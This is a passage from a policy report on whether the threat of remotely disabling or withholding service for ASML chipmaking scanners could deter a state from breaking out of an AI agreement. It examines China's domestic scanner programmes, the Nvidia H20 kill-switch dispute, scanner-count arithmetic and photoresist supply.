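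A threat to deny service is still easier to believe than a threat of air strikes, because it is much less drastic. Schelling observes that landlords prefer turning off a tenant's water and electricity to evicting the tenant by force. Cutting off supplies does little harm on the first day, so it is less likely to provoke a violent response. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and the French complied. But the French depended completely on those supplies, and Truman could cut them off without the help of two other governments.

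Even an uncertain threat would make leaving slower and more expensive. A cautious state would have to buy spare parts, train engineers and try to bypass the locks before it could rely on its fabs to keep running, and it couldn't be sure that any of this would work until ASML had withdrawn its support. If these preparations took a year, the state would have to delay its breakout by a year, and inspectors would have that time to notice them.

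## Whether the threat speeds up domestic scanner programmes

A state could also prepare for disablement by building its own scanners, which ASML could neither switch off nor refuse to service. China has been trying to do this since 2002. If the threat of disablement made China try harder, the threat would weaken each year an agreement lasted, even if China had no plans to leave.

### ASML's warning and the reply

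On 14 October 2026 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026) reports that Dassen also thought the act might lead Chinese companies to copy Western technology illegally sooner. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has compared China to a person in a desert who hears that no more food is coming, and asked how long that person would take to start producing their own, according to Global Times.

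These warnings are about a ban that would apply whatever China did. An AI agreement could instead let Chinese fabs keep buying and servicing ASML's scanners for as long as China complied. That matters because a new scanner improves mainly through use in working fabs, and a fab that tries one risks ruining wafers. Lin Qingyuan, a semiconductor analyst at Bernstein, told the *Financial Times* that restrictions could push Chinese fabs to work with local scanner makers, which would then improve much faster than expected. The Next Web adds that fabs will accept those losses only when they can't buy something better.

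Nikkei Asia reports that SMIC and the memory maker CXMT have continued trials of domestic equipment other than scanners despite significant yield losses. Chinese chipmakers also give local toolmakers data from foreign machines to help the toolmakers adjust their own. A chipmaker that could keep buying ASML scanners would have less reason to go to this trouble for a Chinese one, so a conditional threat should speed up the domestic programme less than a ban would. The threat could still lead the government to spend more, because a government has to plan for a crisis in a way that a chipmaker does not.

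John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee and a sponsor of the bill, told *Het Financieele Dagblad* that China would "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market, according to IO+. An executive at a Japanese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that Chinese customers were buying more than they needed while aggressively trying to replace their foreign suppliers. The city of Beijing, where SMIC is expanding, has made a fully domestic supply chain for chip equipment a goal of its five-year plan.

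Some American lawmakers also argue that supplying China helps it copy foreign machines. In a letter described in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. lawmakers demand sales ban on chipmaking tools to China*, they warn that Chinese companies can use foreign components to reverse-engineer machines as well as repair them. Dassen, by contrast, expects more copying if ASML has to leave. Several industry executives supported the lawmakers' view, telling Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies often buy foreign machines to study how they fit together. But China already has more than 300 immersion scanners, so its engineers would still have plenty to study if sales of new ones were banned.

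Most of the people making these arguments have something to gain from them. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, and its Chinese sales rose 109% between the second and third quarters, according to the *Global Times*. Moolenaar wants Congress to pass the bill, which would look less costly if ASML were going to lose the Chinese market anyway. The Dutch parliament has told Congress that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026), but its members also have an interest in protecting ASML's jobs and taxes. Lin has no such obvious stake, but his claim is a judgement about what could happen rather than a measurement.

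Dassen and Moolenaar could both be right. China may be determined to replace ASML and still do it sooner under pressure. A ban can also reduce the chips China makes now while increasing the number of scanners it builds later. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026) quotes a letter to the secretary of state in which Moolenaar argued that blocking EUV exports had put China at least seven years behind the leading edge. Even if that is correct, it doesn't show how much the block sped up China's work on its own scanners.

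### Where China's immersion scanners stand

Three companies matter most. The oldest is Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which began in 2002 and has built scanners for 90-nanometre chips, several generations behind what AI chips require. According to *Nikkei Asia*, a customer told one toolmaking executive that an SMEE scanner still didn't work properly after a year in its fab. The others are Yuliangsheng, which the *Financial Times* describes as a spin-off from the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier, and Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has no website and hasn't disclosed anything about its work.

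Huawei coordinates much of the effort. It invests in companies throughout the lithography supply chain and helps them get their machines into fabs. Lin described this as "a project management role" and argued that a prototype achieves nothing unless thousands of suppliers and customers act together. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier.

In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng. The machine can print 28-nanometre-generation chips in single exposures, and SMIC was using multi-patterning to try to reach 7 nanometres. Huawei has since begun testing the machine on its own production lines, according to The Next Web, and other fabs have bought domestic scanners to try. They still rely on ASML's scanners for production.

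Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Reuters, 28 July 2026) identified Aishengna as the company behind a plan to build about five immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The *Financial Times* reported a target of 12 for Yuliangsheng by the end of 2026. The two targets may count some of the same machines, because Potkin's source said that Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and company records give Aishengna and Yuliangsheng the same address. If both reports are accurate, the total planned for 2026 is between 12 and about 17. Neither company has confirmed any of this.

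It is also unclear how many scanners have reached customers. The Information, which broke the story, expected deliveries to SMIC, CXMT and the chipmaker Hua Hong later in 2026. Three days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five. Those five may have gone to fabs for testing, which is far short of making chips for sale. No public report since September appears to confirm that a named fab has accepted one for production. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported that SMEE displayed new scanners in November and claimed they were moving into volume production, but SMEE was promoting its own products.

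Potkin's source was announcing a Chinese success, but said the Aishengna machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase told investors that building a handful of scanners is much easier than building ones that stay fast, accurate and reliable over thousands of wafer runs.

### The foreign parts inside

SMEE claims that more than 90% of the key components in its chip-printing machines are Chinese, but the rest could include the hardest to make. Yuliangsheng's scanner has Zeiss projection lenses, which industry insiders told the *Financial Times* are available second-hand in China. If a lens comes from an ASML scanner that could still have been repaired, China gets a slow machine instead of the chance to run a fast one.

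Huawei is trying to replace Zeiss too. Its venture arm and another fund it backs have invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a precision optics maker that split from a larger company in 2022. The second fund paid about $15 million for a 37% stake in 2023, a small sum for such a difficult task. Huawei has also invested in RSLaser, the Chinese maker of light sources.

A fab also needs photoresist, the light-sensitive film that coats each wafer, and even a Chinese scanner with no foreign parts would be useless without it. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the kind that immersion scanners use.

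Forecasts of when China will have competitive scanners differ by about a decade. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, told the *Global Times* that the domestic industry would gradually become competitive between 2028 and 2030. Lin expects the machines to need several years to approach ASML's productivity. AI Futures Project puts commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s, and the headline on James's article gives 2038 for a viable scanner for 7-nanometre chips. The five machines reported from Shanghai need more testing and fall short of commercial-scale production, so they do not contradict the mid-2030s forecast, although ChinaTechNews presented them as evidence against it in *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

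A state breaking out of the agreement could use scanners that no commercial fab would want, so the date that matters for deterrence may be earlier than any of these.

### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV scanner. It could produce EUV light but had not yet printed a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In July 2026 Potkin still described the machine as years from production.

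ASML's history suggests a longer wait for useful numbers of machines, since 13 years passed between its first sample EUV scanners and the use of EUV scanners to make the most advanced processors. China could move faster because it knows the design works and has former ASML engineers to help. Even so, for an agreement signed in the next year or two, Chinese immersion scanners would become a concern long before Chinese EUV ones.

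### Did the shut-off report change anything?

If knowledge of an off-switch drives buyers to build their own machines, China should have done something differently after Bloomberg's report of May 2024. The main public milestones are these:

| Year | Pressure from abroad | Chinese scanner programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | | SMEE begins |
| 2019 | Dutch government blocks the first EUV delivery | EUV project begins at about this time |
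| 2021 | | SiCarrier begins |
| 2022 | US export controls of October | Zhiqi Photonics splits from its parent |
| 2023 | Dutch restrictions on some immersion scanners | Aishengna begins in August with 7 billion yuan; a Huawei-backed fund invests in Zhiqi |
| 2024 | Shut-off report of 21 May | State chip fund starts its third phase in May, with 344 billion yuan |
| 2025 | | SMIC tests a Yuliangsheng scanner; Reuters reveals the EUV prototype |
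| 2026 | MATCH Act introduced in April | News of Aishengna's production emerges in July; SMEE shows new scanners in November |

All the companies in the table existed before the shut-off report. Aishengna, the one now reported to be mass-producing immersion scanners, had started nine months earlier with the equivalent of $1 billion. The third phase of the state chip fund, which concentrates on lithography, started in the same month as the report. The timing must be a coincidence, because no government raises 344 billion yuan ($48 billion) within days in response to a news story.

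Later milestones mostly result from earlier investment. SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng scanner 16 months after the report, but designing and building an immersion scanner from scratch takes longer than that. For the same reason, the MATCH Act can't have produced the scanners that Aishengna was building three months after the Act was introduced.

The report could still have sped up work already under way, for example by persuading officials to approve more money. Chinese purchases are weak evidence against this. China accounted for 41% of ASML's system sales in 2024, and two memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have reportedly stockpiled enough equipment for three years of expansion. Stockpiling scanners protects a fab against a ban on sales but not against the scanners being disabled remotely, so Chinese fabs evidently worried more about a ban or had no other scanners to buy.

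This test is weak, however, because Bloomberg's sources described EUV scanners in Taiwan, and ASML has never shipped an EUV scanner to China. Chinese engineers may also have assumed all along that ASML could disable its machines, as the technology founder Luo Guozhao suggested in 2024. An agreement that openly put locks on China's own scanners would be much harder for Beijing to ignore.

Export bans explain the timing of China's scanner programmes better than the shut-off report does. SiCarrier, Aishengna and the lens investments all followed the EUV block of 2019. Nikkei Asia, citing people briefed on the matter, reports that American controls have created a golden era for Chinese toolmakers, and the combined revenue of the five largest has grown by 473% since 2019. But SMEE began 17 years before the block, so China would have pursued its own scanners without it, though perhaps more slowly.

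China has also been under at least as much pressure to develop its own lithography machines as its own etching or deposition machines, but has made much less progress on them. Chinese companies can now sell competitive machines for most other steps in chipmaking, while their immersion scanners are still in testing. This suggests that technical difficulty holds the scanner programme back more than lack of motivation does. If so, another threat would speed it up only slightly, because China is already trying about as hard as it can.

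### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

China reacted much more sharply in 2025 to an alleged kill switch in AI chips. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain supposed security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The American government had agreed weeks earlier to let Nvidia resume selling it. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

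Nvidia denied that its chips had any kill switch or backdoor, and argued that building one in would help hackers. Nobody published evidence that one existed. Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from using the H20. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told the largest Chinese technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

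The allegation may have been partly a pretext. Beijing wanted companies to buy Huawei's chips and others made in China, and a security warning gave it a publicly defensible reason to press them to do so. According to the *Financial Times*, regulators had concluded by September that domestic chips were about as good as those Nvidia could legally sell in China. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that fear of a kill switch alone changed Chinese policy.

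China could turn away Nvidia's restricted chips because it had a substitute, but it had none for ASML's scanners and kept buying them after the 2024 report. As Chinese scanners improve, the government will find it easier to steer fabs away from foreign machines that have a lock, whether it fears the lock or only wants an excuse. A treaty lock would therefore probably drive away few buyers in its first years and more later.

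The dispute also began over only a proposal. Nobody had shown that Nvidia's chips could shut down remotely, but the regulator cited American lawmakers' public calls for tracking. A government that threatened to disable China's scanners outside any agreement would give China similar grounds for objection and get no promise in return. China would have more reason to accept a lock that it had negotiated itself, particularly if the other parties' scanners had one too.

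### What a slow Chinese scanner would be worth

A Chinese scanner doesn't need to match ASML's to weaken the deterrent. By the earlier estimates, nine ASML scanners could print the logic and memory for the 1.5 million AI chips that Huawei will probably make in 2026, and 31 could do so for 5 million. Those estimates assume a machine that prints 275 wafers an hour and loses half its time to repairs, tests and waiting. For a Chinese scanner that prints w wafers an hour and loses the same share of its time:

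Chinese scanners needed = ASML scanners needed × 275 / w

| Wafers an hour | Scanners for 1.5 million AI chips a year | Scanners for 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 500 | About 1,700 |
| 20 | About 120 | About 430 |
| 50 | About 50 | About 170 |
| 100 | About 25 | About 85 |

According to Bits&Chips, Chinese scanners can currently process at most a handful of wafers an hour, a rate at which they would add almost nothing to a breakout. If they reached 100 wafers an hour, the 25 machines that Aishengna reportedly plans to build by the end of 2027 could supply Huawei's whole AI chip programme at its 2026 size. Poor overlay would increase the number of scanners needed, since a fab that got half as many good chips from each wafer would need twice as many scanners.

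The state could also divide the work, giving Chinese scanners the easiest third of the immersion exposures and leaving the tightest layers to ASML's machines. A programme of 5 million chips would then need about 21 ASML scanners instead of 31. If 5% of a 300-scanner fleet failed each month, the programme could continue for 52 months instead of 44. At a 20% monthly loss, it could continue for 12 months instead of 10. Achieving these modest gains would take nearly 30 Chinese scanners, each processing 100 wafers an hour.

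Chinese scanners would make a much bigger difference against a licence lock that the state could not bypass. Such a lock would stop every ASML machine within 90 days and reduce new chip production almost to zero. With 25 Chinese scanners, the state could still make about 70,000 AI chips a year at five wafers an hour, 290,000 at 20, or nearly 1.5 million at 100.

Domestic scanners could also affect a decision to leave before they were much use in production. Leaders who had spent billions on one might hear optimistic reports about it from the companies they funded. If they believed those reports and left the agreement, the other parties could still disable ASML's machines, but the threat would already have failed to deter them.

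An agreement would therefore have to cover domestic scanners from the start. Inspectors could count the scanners as they left the factory, and the parties could limit how many each state built or require the same lock that ASML's machines carry. The lock would be harder to trust on a Chinese machine, because a company under Beijing's control would write the software and could include a way to bypass the lock. China could raise the same objection about ASML and the Dutch government.

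The parties could also reduce demand for Chinese scanners by guaranteeing that complying fabs could buy ASML scanners and have them serviced. This would remove the advantage that Lin thinks restrictions give local suppliers, but China would then have more ASML scanners if it left the agreement. If Chinese scanners would otherwise become good enough for a breakout in 2035, and an unpopular lock brought that forward to 2033, an agreement signed in 2027 would lose two of its eight years of protection.

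Photoresist would give the other parties some control over the use of Chinese scanners as well as ASML's. Japanese companies make most of the world's supply, and it keeps for months rather than years, so a state could not stockpile enough for a long breakout. If Japan stopped exports to a state that left the agreement, that state's fabs would run short of photoresist whoever had built their scanners, unless its own chemical companies had learned to make a replacement.
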